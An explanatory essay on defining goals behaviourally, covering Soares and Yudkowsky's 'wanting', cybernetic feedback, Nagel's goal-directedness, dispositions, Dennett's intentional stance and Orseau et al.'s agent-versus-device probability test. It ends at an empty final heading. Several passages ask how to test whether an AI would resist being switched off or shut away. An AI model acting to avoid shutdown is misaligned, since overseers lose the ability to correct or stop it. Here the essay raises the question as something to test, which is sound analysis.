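# Defining an agent's goals by what it steers towards

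## What it means to call a steady tendency a goal

People often explain events by naming goals, as when they say that the cat at the door wants to get out or that the chess player is after the bishop. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have never agreed on what makes such an explanation true. On the behavioural account, a system such as a person, animal or machine has a goal if it keeps bringing about the same outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles, whatever goes on inside it.

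Nobody says that a kitchen blender wants to blend apples, though it does so dependably whenever someone fills it and presses the switch. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (2023) describes a stranger blender, an example he borrows from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. This one spits out oranges, crawls to the pantry, fills itself with apples and plugs itself in. People might well start to talk as though it had a goal, even without knowing how it was wired. Both machines end up with blended apples, but the second supplies whatever is missing instead of depending on a person to arrange every condition of success.

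Soares generalizes the example into a definition, under which an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome "across a wide array of starting setups and despite a wide variety of obstacles". The phrase refers to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only observable behaviour, and Soares does not claim that the AI works internally like a person with a craving. His post also argues that any system able to carry out long, difficult tasks will want things in this sense, but that is a claim about the world rather than part of the definition. In *Learning to Want*, a page of online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly write that an AI that wants something will "reliably steer the world toward certain sorts of outcomes", with or without human-style feelings. They add that it anticipates obstacles,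 which is slightly more demanding, since Soares's 2023 definition would also fit a system that finds a way round each obstacle only after running into it.

In *Instinct and Purpose*, written about a century ago, the psychologist Edward Chace Tolman set out to study "how purpose works rather than how it feels". One of his cases was a hungry kitten that Edward Thorndike had shut in a cage with food outside. The kitten claws, bites and squeezes in no useful order until some movement happens to trip the latch, then it stops struggling, goes out and eats. Tolman counted this blundering as purposeful because the acts vary and continue until one of them removes the condition that set them off. He thought this was true even if the kitten learned nothing from its escape, and disagreed with a colleague who emphasized learning. He assumed that an inner "determining adjustment" keeps the acts going but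 left its mechanism open, so his view falls somewhere between Soares's and the view that the goal is the inner state.

### Goals as inner states, goals as felt desires

Much of cognitive science identifies goals with mental representations. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe them as representations that control behaviour and combine with one another and with knowledge. For example, a runner whose goal is the Boston marathon trains, eats well and turns up at the start on the right day. If she also aims to avoid injury, she lengthens her practice runs gradually, and if she learns that stretching helps, she starts to stretch.

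On this view, evidence for a goal is evidence that behaviour depends on a representation of the outcome. For example, an experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. If the rat stops running to the old place with minimal training, researchers take this as a sign of a goal representation. They attribute continued running to the old place to habit. The experimenter observes behaviour and infers something about what is in the rat's head. Recordings from a brain or from the inside of an AI model would also count as evidence. A system could pass every behavioural test and still have no goal if, say, an enormous list of ready-made responses produced everything it did.

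In ordinary speech, "want" also suggests a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She puts the kettle on, but the thought of tea also pleases her and the lack of it bothers her. In pleasure-based theories, these feelings are the essential part, and to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. The philosopher Galen Strawson supports such a theory by describing creatures that can feel but have no disposition to act, a condition that some neurological injuries might produce in people. He thinks these creatures would have desires, though on the behavioural account they have no goals. The odd blender is the opposite case, since it has a goal on that account but no feelings.

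The evidence here would be Nora's reports, her expression and perhaps her brain activity. Even the role of brain activity is disputed. Carolyn Morillo identifies pleasure with the release of dopamine in the brain's reward system, while Timothy Schroeder regards the same activity as a cause of pleasure. A machine has no such system, so it is far from clear what to look for.

The felt-desire account may not compete with defining goals by what an agent steers towards. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, which introduces part of his 2025 book, holds that affective desires are quite distinct from the goal states with which many philosophers conflate them. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that characterises desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, and that requires no particular feeling. If either view is right, one can attribute a goal to an agent without first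 settling whether it feels anything.

Among philosophical theories of desire, the closest to Soares's definition is the one that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as the most widely held. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics reply that a woman who stutters is disposed to act so as to stutter, but nobody would infer that she desires to. The usual repair is to add belief to the definition. To desire to stutter, she would have to be disposed to do whatever she believed would make her stutter, and she is not. Soares's wording excludes the case for a different reason, which is that she does nothing to protect the stutter, even though it recurs. If a therapist teaches her a technique that prevents it, she does not look for ways around the technique.

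### The case for a definition from outside

The reasons for the behavioural definition are largely practical. An observer can apply it by putting oranges in the blender, pulling out the plug and waiting, without first settling questions about consciousness or how to read a brain. The definition also applies to unfamiliar minds. Soares suspects that the details of human emotion come from the particular way evolution built wanting into people and will probably not recur in machines. If so, a test based on similarity to human desire would miss a machine that steered very effectively.

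A strong chess program wins however its opponent moves, and Soares points out that this is the same ability as steering the board into checkmate. An opponent can predict that the program will win without being able to guess its next move.

Taken literally, though, the definition includes too much. Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, quotes Albert Weiss's remark that virtually every raindrop eventually gets to the ocean, whatever leaf or slope it lands on, and that only anthropomorphism makes this the drop's purpose. Raindrops fit the definition because they reach the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case in *The Road to Wanting*, another page for their book. A rock that rolls downhill does not "want" to be lower in their sense, but an object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines,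 and so reached the bottom, would behave as though it did. The difference is that this object responds to obstacles in ways that help it reach the bottom, while a raindrop caught in a hollow stays there.

Their other examples show that this is a matter of degree. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in all sorts of weather, which they call a little like wanting. But if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it runs the heater endlessly. A digger wasp drags a cricket to her burrow and goes in to inspect the burrow before pulling the cricket inside. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the inspection, and the wasp dragged it back and inspected again, about forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp seemed to learn after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Judged by behaviour alone, the second wasp has the better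 claim to a goal, though the difference inside the two animals may be tiny.

The definition leaves open whether a system feels anything and how it works inside, and some critics think this disqualifies it. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, objects to the Yudkowsky and Soares book that a computer only follows its instructions, and that goal-oriented behaviour in an AI is a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency. This doesn't refute the definition, which attributes no independent agency. A tendency that came from training is still a tendency, just as human wants are still real even though they came from evolution. The objection is stronger against loose use of the word "goal". According to the post, the book starts by reasoning about AI *as though* it had wants, but later chapters attribute preferences and self-interest to it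 without that qualification. Showing only that a system steers towards an outcome may justify expecting it to get round the next obstacle of a similar kind, but not concluding that it suffers when it fails or has a self to look after.

### Steering, policies, utilities, ends and means

*Steering* is acting on the environment so that a particular outcome happens more often than it otherwise would. A driver who finds a road closed and takes another route to the same house is steering. The comparison with what would otherwise happen is essential. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it runs. Running at random works as well as any plan, so the mouse's arrival is not evidence that it steered there.

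A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, that gives a system's action for each situation it can observe. For example, a commuter's policy might be to take the bus if it rains and otherwise walk. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast a driver who has memorised a policy, such as a sharp left at the gas station, with one who has learned the street map and can plot new routes. Both drivers have policies in the technical sense, but the second driver's also works on roads she has never driven.

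A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system is taken to prefer. If a café customer's utilities are 10 for tea, 6 for coffee and 0 for nothing, she prefers a certain coffee to an even chance of tea or nothing, because 6 is more than the gamble's average of 5. If we double every number and add five, the comparison becomes 17 against 15, and she still prefers the coffee. As Abel and Ho explain, following the classical work of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the numbers are meaningful only as a way of representing preferences, and any rescaling of this kind leaves those preferences unchanged.

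AI researchers often specify a goal by a *reward* instead, a score for each step along the way. Abel and Ho report a 2021 result that some ways of dividing policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the latest state. Suppose a man puts a black or white sock on his left foot, then on his right, and wants only a matching pair. Let the score for each step depend only on the foot and the colour. Black must then score more than white on the right foot for black-black to beat black-white, but white must score more than black on that foot for white-white to beat white-black. No score can meet both conditions, whereas a utility function over finished pairs can simply rank matching pairs above mismatched ones. An observer who considered only scores of this kind would therefore be unable to identify the man's goal.

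A system pursues a *terminal goal*, or end, for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal*, or means, because it serves another goal. If a woman sets an alarm to catch a train to visit her sister, seeing her sister is the end, and the train no longer matters if her sister decides to come to her. A goal can be both. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

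### What to ask, and in what order

Anyone who attributes a goal has several questions to answer. Their order matters, because a wrong answer early on spoils the later ones.

1. *Which outcome, and under what conditions?* An observer begins with a candidate goal, an outcome proposed for testing, and several candidates usually fit. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse is after this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. They conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. That seems too strong, since one can replace the cheese and see what the mouse does, but such a test separates only the candidates that somebody has thought of. Thorndike noted that his kitten paid little attention to the food outside, so perhaps it wanted out rather than dinner. Early humans, Soares writes, might have seemed to outside observers to be maximising their genetic fitness; then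 people invented birth control.

2. *Is goal talk warranted at all?* For the raindrop, gravity and the slope of the ground explain everything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent in order to predict it, is the best-known approach to this question.

3. *How strongly does the system steer?* A blender that fetches apples from the next shelf and gives up at a closed door has a weaker claim than one that opens the door.

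4. *How much of the result is due to intelligence, knowledge or ability?* A rat that runs to the old water site may want water as much as ever and not know that anyone has moved it.

5. *Is the outcome an end or a means?* If the blender fetches apples only to keep its owner from throwing it away, it should lose interest in apples once the owner prefers pears.

6. *Has a means become an end?* An answer to the fifth question can go out of date. The blender might go on collecting apples long after they have stopped serving any purpose.

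7. *Do the inner workings bear the attribution out?* On the behavioural account they are not what makes it true. They can still reveal that the observer picked the wrong candidate, or that the steering will break down in a situation nobody has tried.

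## Stating the tendency as a disposition, and choosing the tests

Much of the modern discussion of goals as observable tendencies goes back to anti-aircraft gunnery. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the gap between the current state and a goal.

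Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as aiming at a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock does not, even though it was designed for a purpose, because its movement isn't aimed at any final condition.

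Rosenblueth and his co-authors concede that "can interpret" is vague, and try to make the idea more precise by tying purpose to negative feedback. A system with negative feedback receives signals from the goal and uses its present error to correct its course. If the torpedo points too far left, it turns right, and it stops turning as the error disappears. The signals need not continue until the system reaches the goal. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for the snake's eyes to guide the movement, but they still count the strike as purposeful.

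Feedback can also go wrong. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, overshoot further on the other side and finally miss the light altogether. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares this to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to drink a glass of water. The hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Both cases look like purposeful behaviour that fails. But if the machine never reaches the light, its results can't be what makes the light its goal.

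### Persistence and plasticity

The philosophers who took up the idea, including Gerd Sommerhoff, Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel, focused less on any one mechanism than on the pattern of behaviour. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) summarises this pattern in two definitions. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is *persistent* if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, that would otherwise prevent the outcome.

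A falcon shows both, because it makes its way towards prey from wherever it starts in a field and changes its flight when the prey moves. Nagel's favourite case was the system that keeps the water content of a mammal's blood at about 90%. If the animal drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood and the muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the level returns to normal.

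Neither definition mentions purposes, so the philosophers could hope to explain goals entirely in terms of causes. The definitions also don't mention a system's history, so a system that came together by accident could have a goal, and a designed one could have a goal that its designer never intended. Rosenblueth and Wiener later gave the example of a weapon whose organisation makes it home in on innocent people, against its maker's wishes.

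The resulting analysis fits on one line:

*S has goal G if, for every disturbance in range R, S would still reach G.*

S is the system, G is the candidate goal, and R is a set of disturbances that somebody has to specify. If we count a change of starting point as a disturbance, the statement covers plasticity as well as persistence. For a system that maintains a state, such as the one that regulates the amount of water in the blood, "reach" means "return to".

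The word "would" matters most in the line above because it extends the line to disturbances that never happen. The line attributes a disposition to a system, meaning a tendency to behave in a certain way if certain conditions hold, and a system can have a disposition that it never shows. Earlier versions of the theory relied on what systems of a given kind had actually done. The philosopher Lowell Nissen called them "trial and success" theories because they made no provision for goals that a system never reaches.

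Philosophers wanted the analysis to cover everything that has a goal and nothing else. Critics have found problems with both requirements.

### The ball in the bowl

A marble dropped into a bowl from any point on the side ends up at the bottom, and if someone pushes it away, it comes back. It is plastic and persistent by the definitions, but hardly anyone would say that its goal is to be at the bottom. Nagel wanted to exclude such cases, because the term would otherwise apply to "well nigh all processes" and would no longer distinguish anything.

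Nagel tried to exclude cases like a marble in a bowl by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent. Within limits, the value of one at a given moment must be compatible with any value of the others. The marble fails this test because its position on the side of the bowl determines the force that pulls it back. Nagel contrasted this with a steam engine and its Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the engine's speed. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The speed and the spread depend on each other only because of how somebody has connected the engine and the governor.

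In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tests six versions of this condition and rejects them all. The bowl also depends on its structure. If we shatter it or slice off its sides, nothing pushes a displaced marble back, so the marble passes Nagel's test just as the engine does. Requiring two independent variables counts a pendulum as goal-directed if it hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Requiring two independent restoring forces does the same for a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Requiring full independence between the forces that disturb a system and those that restore it excludes the kidneys, whose job is to keep the two in balance. Requiring more complexity doesn't help either, Bedau argues, because a pendulum's rubber band could vary with the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge.

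Nagel's attempt therefore fails. Bedau thinks the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom has no value to anyone. If a creature had a marble and bowl inside it as an organ of balance, the marble would roll in the same way but would be part of a goal-directed system. Requiring value matches many of our intuitions, but it is a poor test for predicting what a system will do. People wrongly targeted by a homing weapon need to know that it will follow them round a corner, even if it benefits nobody.

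A simpler remedy is to put something in the way, as we did with the raindrop. If we fix a ridge of clay across the marble's path, the marble stops there, whereas a beetle would walk round it. The marble reaches G only if the range of tests includes pushes but no barriers.

This leaves a difference of degree, which Nagel may not have minded. In a passage Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel recalls that before Newton people regarded even falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. He calls it an open question whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis. A separate problem is how much a system must cope with before it is worth describing in terms of goals, and whether Dennett's thermostat qualifies.

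### The cat at the empty mousehole

Israel Scheffler raised the opposite difficulty. In his example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. The cat's actual behavior fits being after a bird just as well as being after a mouse, even though it seems obvious that the cat is after a mouse.

Describing what the cat would do seems to solve the problem of the missing mouse. If a mouse appeared, the cat would chase it, and would keep chasing if the mouse ran behind the sofa. So R has to include situations that supply whatever is missing, as well as ones that put something in the way. But Scheffler noticed that the cat would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, so the same reasoning implies that it is crouching at the mousehole in order to get cream.

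One solution is to distinguish the cat's goals from the goal of this particular crouch. Most cats probably do steer towards cream when there is some about, but to find out what this crouch is for, we need to ask what it depends on. If the cat moves to another hole when it sees the mouse leave that way, but stays where it is when someone puts the cream away for good, it is waiting for the mouse. It might be wrong that there is a mouse in the hole, but that wouldn't change what it is waiting for.

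The same approach helps with a system that reaches several outcomes at once. During a cold winter, a boiler with a thermostat keeps a house warm and burns gas. Both outcomes recur however the weather varies, so both pass. On a mild day, the boiler stops burning gas and the house stays warm, so burning gas was a by-product. If two outcomes occur together under every disturbance in R, the observer has to add a disturbance that separates them. Sometimes none exists, as with winning a game of chess and the opponent's losing it, and then calling either one the goal leads to the same predictions. A system can also have several goals. A human body keeps both its temperature and the amount of water in its blood steady, and each of these outcomes passes its own tests.

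### Masks, finks and mimics

Philosophers later ran into the same problems with ordinary dispositions. A natural definition of fragility, for example, is that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Tugby shows that the counterexamples to such definitions closely match older counterexamples to the theory of goals, although hardly anyone had noticed.

A *mask*, or antidote, stops a disposition from having its usual effect without removing the disposition. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods pushed into the pile prevent the reaction by absorbing the radiation. Tugby applies the idea to goals with the example of a bird of prey that lives among unusual shadows, which disorient it and make it keep missing. It is still trying to kill its prey as much as any other bird.

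A *fink* removes the disposition at the moment of the test. C. B. Martin, who introduced the term, described a live wire attached to a machine that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, but current would never flow from it into the conductor. In the equivalent case for goals, the cat's owner arrives with fresh salmon just as the mouse comes out, and the cat forgets the mouse. Nissen had already thought of a man who really wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating.

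With a *mimic*, the effect appears without the disposition. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes a noise when struck, and a neighbour who hates the noise enough to come and tear the dish apart. The dish would break if someone struck it, but only because of the neighbour. Douglas Ehring gives the example of a bird of prey that regularly wounds its victims instead of killing them because its aim is poor. Its behaviour suggests that its goal is to wound, but it is trying to kill.

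Lewis proposed dealing with finks by asking what would happen if the thing kept, for long enough, the internal properties that give it the disposition. For the cat, we ask whether it would catch the mouse if it stayed in its present state of mind throughout the chase. This excludes the case of the salmon, which changes the cat's state of mind. It doesn't exclude the case of the shadows, which leave the bird unchanged, or the case of the bird with poor aim.

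Andrew Woodfield also considered, on behalf of the theory, adding the condition that no obstacles are present. But then we need to know what counts as an obstacle. Nobody could list them all, and if an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the analysis means only that S reaches G unless something stops it, which is true of every system and every outcome.

These cases trouble an observer less than someone who wants a perfect definition, because an observer can run another test. We can watch the first bird in even light. We can also give the second bird slower prey, and if it kills and eats them, wounding was not its goal. Finks are harder, because testing the system may change what it is after. The observer has to watch without intervening, or find a test that the system doesn't notice.

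### Goal-directedness as a real power

Tugby goes further and suggests treating goal-directedness as a power, meaning a real, irreducible property of a system. Systems often fail to reach their goals, so a theory that reduces goals to behaviour has to refer to what the system would do. Every obvious way of spelling this out meets counterexamples, and the provisos that would remove them are circular or empty. Many philosophers who faced the same problem with dispositions stopped trying to reduce them to something else and accepted them as powers. On Tugby's view, a goal-directed system has a power that it can exercise from many starting points and despite obstacles.

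This view reverses Nagel's order of explanation. The cat would chase the mouse because it has the goal, so its tendency to chase is a symptom of the goal and doesn't constitute it. The view also removes the puzzle about failure, because a power is for a particular result whether or not that result ever comes about, just as salt in a dry cupboard is still soluble. It can allow for degrees as well, because dispositions seem to come in degrees.

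Tugby does not claim to have refuted the reductionists, and he mentions difficulties with his own account. If the standard of persistence is low, most powers, or even all, may count as goals. It is also unclear how to treat someone who pursues an impossible goal, since it is odd to credit anyone with a power to do the impossible.

A reductionist can reply by dropping the word "every". David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that a thing has a disposition if it would show the effect in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. Similarly, S has goal G if it would reach G in a suitable proportion of the cases in R. Owners rarely turn up with salmon just as a mouse appears, so the cat keeps its goal. Tugby regards the proposal as one of the more promising ones but says it faces a triviality worry. Certainly, anyone who can choose the proportion afterwards can get whatever verdict they like.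 The proposal also doesn't help with the bird that wounds nearly every time.

The reductionist can also question the inference from "nobody has found an exact definition" to "the property is irreducible". Nobody has an exact definition of a chair either, but few people conclude that being a chair is a basic feature of the world. That inference seems to me the weakest step in the case for powers, at least when the case rests on the counterexamples alone.

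In practice, both sides of the dispute need the same tests. Even if the cat has an irreducible power, we still have to find out whether it is a power to catch mice or to get cream, and the only way to do so from outside is to see what the cat does when circumstances change.

### Goals that allow for error

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama start from living bodies and their habits. Scientists often describe a goal as an *attractor*, a state that a system tends towards from a range of starting conditions, like the bottom of the marble's bowl. Barandiaran and Rama object that if goals are only attractors, a system can never make a mistake, because wherever it ends up counts as its goal. Death would then be the main goal of every living thing. An attractor also keeps attracting a system that has already reached it, whereas a person who has had a drink stops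 looking for one.

Their alternative treats a goal as a constraint on how an agent's habits of perceiving and moving fit together. The constraint creates a tension between the present situation and one that would satisfy the goal, and this tension shapes what the agent does until it is resolved. Goals are nested within other goals. Suppose someone at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. Finding none in the refrigerator or the pantry, she tries a shop, which doesn't have her brand, and then a café, which does, before going back to look for the glass. After each failure she tries another means to the same end, and if she ran out of means she would turn to some other way of enjoying the party. The highest goal is to maintain the agent's whole organisation of habits, which makes her the agent she is.

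From this they derive requirements for the beginning, middle and end of an action. The goal must shape the behaviour from the start, so a man who happens to find a 50-euro note was not walking down the street in order to find it, though he does bend down in order to pick it up. During the action, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another strategy, roughly as Nagel required. The main addition is the requirements for the end. After success, the agent should move on to something else. After failure, it should adjust, try a substitute or give up in a way that makes sense given its other goals. A broken washing machine that repeats the same cycle forever does none of these.

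Barandiaran and Rama also require that failure have consequences for the agent itself. They argue that a robot that halts when the job is done may be following instructions and indifferent to the result. This requirement excludes most present machines, however well they steer, and the behavioural account gives no reason to accept it. Their requirements for endings are useful without it, because anyone can observe what a system does just after it succeeds or fails, and tests that stop at the moment of arrival miss this behaviour.

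### Choosing the range

Suppose somebody says a robot vacuum cleaner has the goal of returning to its charging dock. Whether this is true depends on R, and some choices of R are better than others.

Each item in R should be a disturbance that would keep the robot from the dock if it did not adjust. Starting the robot ten centimetres from the dock, already pointed at it, tests nothing. R should include barriers as well as changes of position, or the marble would pass. Some of the tests should also separate the candidate goal from its rivals. If someone moves the dock across the room and the robot goes to the old spot, it was steering towards a place rather than the dock. If someone unplugs the dock and puts a live one next to it, we may learn whether the robot is steering towards the dock or the electricity.

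Some failures should not count against the claim. If a robot fails to get back because it has no wheels, the failure is not evidence about its goal. But the observer has to choose these exclusions before the test, and for reasons other than its result. Otherwise the observer can excuse every failure, and the claim is reduced to Woodfield's empty version, that the robot gets back unless something stops it.

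A closed door is harder to classify. If the robot could push the door open and doesn't, that counts against the attribution. If it has no way to open the door, its failure to arrive isn't evidence either way, but we can still learn from whether it looks for another way round, waits by the door or carries on cleaning.

The range of conditions tested should also match how the answer will be used. The owner wants to know whether the robot will cope with chairs and rugs. Someone who wonders if it would resist being shut in a cupboard needs different tests, because a thousand successful trips round the furniture are almost no evidence about that. So it is best to state the range along with the goal. The owner can learn more about what to expect from "it returns to its dock from anywhere on this floor if the doors are open" than from "it wants to go home".

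### Does the chess program want to win?

The chess program wins whatever moves its opponent makes, but it does nothing if the opponent overturns the board. It doesn't protest, set the pieces up again or claim the game.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, an online post responding to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay *The Problem*, argues that a chess program does not want to win. The post accepts that the program optimises winning, or something close to it, among legal chess moves. But the program makes no illegal moves and ignores its opponent's, and it doesn't try to frustrate human opponents or look for more games to win. Many utility functions look like "trying to win" when we consider only legal moves, but very few of them still do in the wider world, and training on chess does nothing to favour those few.

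A MIRI employee who worked on the essay argued for the other verdict in a reply to the post. The employee thinks chess programs do pursue goals, and that they are safe because they are narrow and can take very few actions. As the employee recalls, the essay used chess to answer two common objections, that AIs will never be better than people at cognitive tasks and that they will never pursue goals robustly over long periods. The answer to the second is that a chess program seems to pursue a single goal, winning, even through very long games.

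The two seem to agree about everything the program does, but they differ over R. If R contains every legal reply by a human opponent, the program reaches checkmate across an enormous number of disturbances, each of which would have saved the opponent if the program had not responded. If R also contains overturned boards, the program fails at once.

The overturned board is weak evidence about a program's goals. An ordinary program has no camera to see the board and no arm to set it up again, so it is unable to reset the board, just as the robot is unable to open the door. Adding an arm would not settle the matter, because the program would need new training to use it and would then be a different system.

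The illegal move is a better test because it does reach the program. Suppose the opponent puts an extra queen on the board and the software accepts the position. A person who wanted to win would object, but the program will look for the best legal move from there. The program therefore steers towards checkmate by legal moves from whatever position it receives, which is narrower than winning as people understand it.

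If that is the candidate goal, both verdicts are partly right. The program has this goal to a very high degree, so it would be foolish to bet against it on the grounds that it doesn't really want anything. But nothing in its games supports the prediction that it would avoid a loss by stopping someone from switching it off. Supporting that prediction would require a system that can notice the switch and do something about it, and tests in which someone reaches for the switch.

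## Deciding whether a system has goals at all

The marble in the bowl, the thermostat and the chess program each pass some range of tests. Daniel Dennett proposes judging talk of goals by how much it helps with prediction. Saying that the marble wants something adds nothing to an account of its rolling, but hardly anyone could follow the chess program without supposing that it is trying to win.

Dennett describes three ways of predicting a system. With the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what the system is made of. With the *design stance*, we assume that it does what its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set without knowing what is inside. With the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent. We work out what it wants and what it ought to believe given what it can observe, then predict that it will do whatever serves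 those wants. For example, we predict a chess program's move by looking for a good one. If this stance predicts the program well and the alternatives are worse or hopelessly slow, then on Dennett's view the program has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, whether or not anyone has found them inside it.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's physical and intentional stances into two competing ways to describe a system, leaving out his design stance. A *device* description directly specifies the system's outputs given its inputs. An *agent* description specifies what the system optimises and derives the outputs from that.

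A stone ends up on the ground whatever height it falls from, much as the raindrop ends up in the ocean. Newton's laws give the stone's path directly, but if we say that it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other curve.

Dennett regards the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. An observer can describe it as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). The two descriptions are about equally short and usually lead to the same predictions, so either will do.

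The game-playing computer is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game go. One part of it, the policy network, plays at a high level even without the full program's search through future moves. On its own, the network is as reactive as the thermostat, since it takes in a position and outputs a move. Yet a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" takes six words. So it can be natural to describe a system as having goals even if it doesn't look ahead.

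### From two descriptions to a probability

Orseau and colleagues make the comparison by recording the system's inputs and outputs at each step, then calculating how probable the outputs would be if the system were a device and if it were an agent.

The device likelihood, *D*, is based on a large collection of input-output rules, each of which assigns probabilities to the next output given everything that has happened so far. Each rule has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. *D* is the weighted average of the probabilities that the rules give to the outputs that actually occurred.

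For agents, they take a list of possible goals, also with weights, and compute the best actions for each goal in the system's environment. Since real agents make mistakes, they assume that an agent takes one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the rest at random. Nobody knows the error rate ε in advance, so they average over every value from 0 to 1. Averaging again over the goals gives the agent likelihood, *A*. If the observer starts out thinking that "agent" and "device" are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

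*probability of "agent" = A / (A + D)*

Averaging prevents either side from being scored by an explanation chosen after seeing the record. Some input-output rule reproduces any finite record exactly, so if devices were scored by their best rule, they would never lose the comparison. A collection of rules flexible enough to fit every possible record has to spread its probability over all of those records, and therefore gives little to each.

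### Ten moves on a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with four coloured balloons. The only possible goals are the four balloons, weighted equally. An agent knows the whole map, while a device reacts only to the kind of square in front of it and its own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible responses to each, so there are about 280 trillion fixed rules a device could follow.

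Suppose the grid has no inner walls and the triangle moves five squares up and then five right, which brings it to the red balloon. If the triangle is an agent heading for that balloon, up and right are equally good for the first five moves, so even a perfect agent has only a 1/2 chance of making each of them. For the last five, right is the only best move. Averaging (1 − ε)^10 over all error rates ε gives 1/11, and red has a weight of 1/4. So *A* is about 1/4 × (1/2)^5 × 1/11, or 0.0007. The other three balloons can only add to this.

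The device formula amounts to a learning rule. The probability of a move is (*n* + 1)/(*m* + 4), where *n* is the number of times the triangle has already made that move in the same situation and *m* is the number of times it has already been in that situation. The first move has no predecessor, so its probability is 1/4. The next five moves all follow an "up", and the triangle goes up four times and then right, which gives 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 1/8, or 1/280. The last four moves follow a "right" and give 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7, or 1/35. *D* is the product of these three probabilities, about 0.000026, and the probability of "agent" is 0.97.

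That calculation contains a small mistake. Before the last move, the square in front of the triangle holds a balloon, so the triangle is in a new situation, where every move has a probability of 1/4. Correcting this lowers *D* to about 0.000011 and raises the probability of "agent" to 0.98. If we also assume that the triangle was facing up at the start, that probability goes back to 0.97, so these details hardly matter here.

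The starting odds matter much more. An observer who began with a 1% probability that the triangle was an agent would end up at only about 39%. The choice of devices matters too. A wind-up toy built to go five squares up and five right would produce exactly this path and get the same 0.98 probability of being an agent, because none of the devices on the list can count to five. Moving the balloon would expose the toy, but a single path to a single balloon doesn't include that test.

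### What the triangle did

In the experiments, an experimenter chose the triangle's moves, so it had no inner workings to examine. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds in favour of "device" were more than 200 million to one. The odds also strongly favoured "device" when the triangle followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues note that we are less tempted to say such a triangle wants to avoid walls once we know the rule that it turns whenever there is a wall in front of it.

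When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of "agent" were about 940 to one. On another run, it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although the shortest route was 36, and the odds were nearly 100,000 to one. An inefficient route can therefore be better evidence of a goal than the shortest one, if it ends somewhere hard to reach.

People often change their minds partway to a goal, so Orseau and colleagues added agents that may switch goals, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, which makes switching less likely over time. They tested these agents on a path that headed for one balloon, turned round before reaching it and went to the green one. The agent description did far worse than the device description when it assumed a single fixed goal, but far better when it allowed switching. Each switch lowers the probability that the agent description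 gives to the behaviour, however, so a system that seemed to want something new at every step would soon be better described as a device.

The last path was random, and after 100 steps the probability of "device" was 92%. However, a fair four-sided die would have given those 100 moves a probability about 20 times higher than the devices did. The method assumes that every system is one of its devices or one of its agents, so a high probability of "device" may just mean that the devices describe the system less poorly than the agents do. An observer should therefore also check how well the more probable description predicts the system's moves.

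### Every behaviour maximises something

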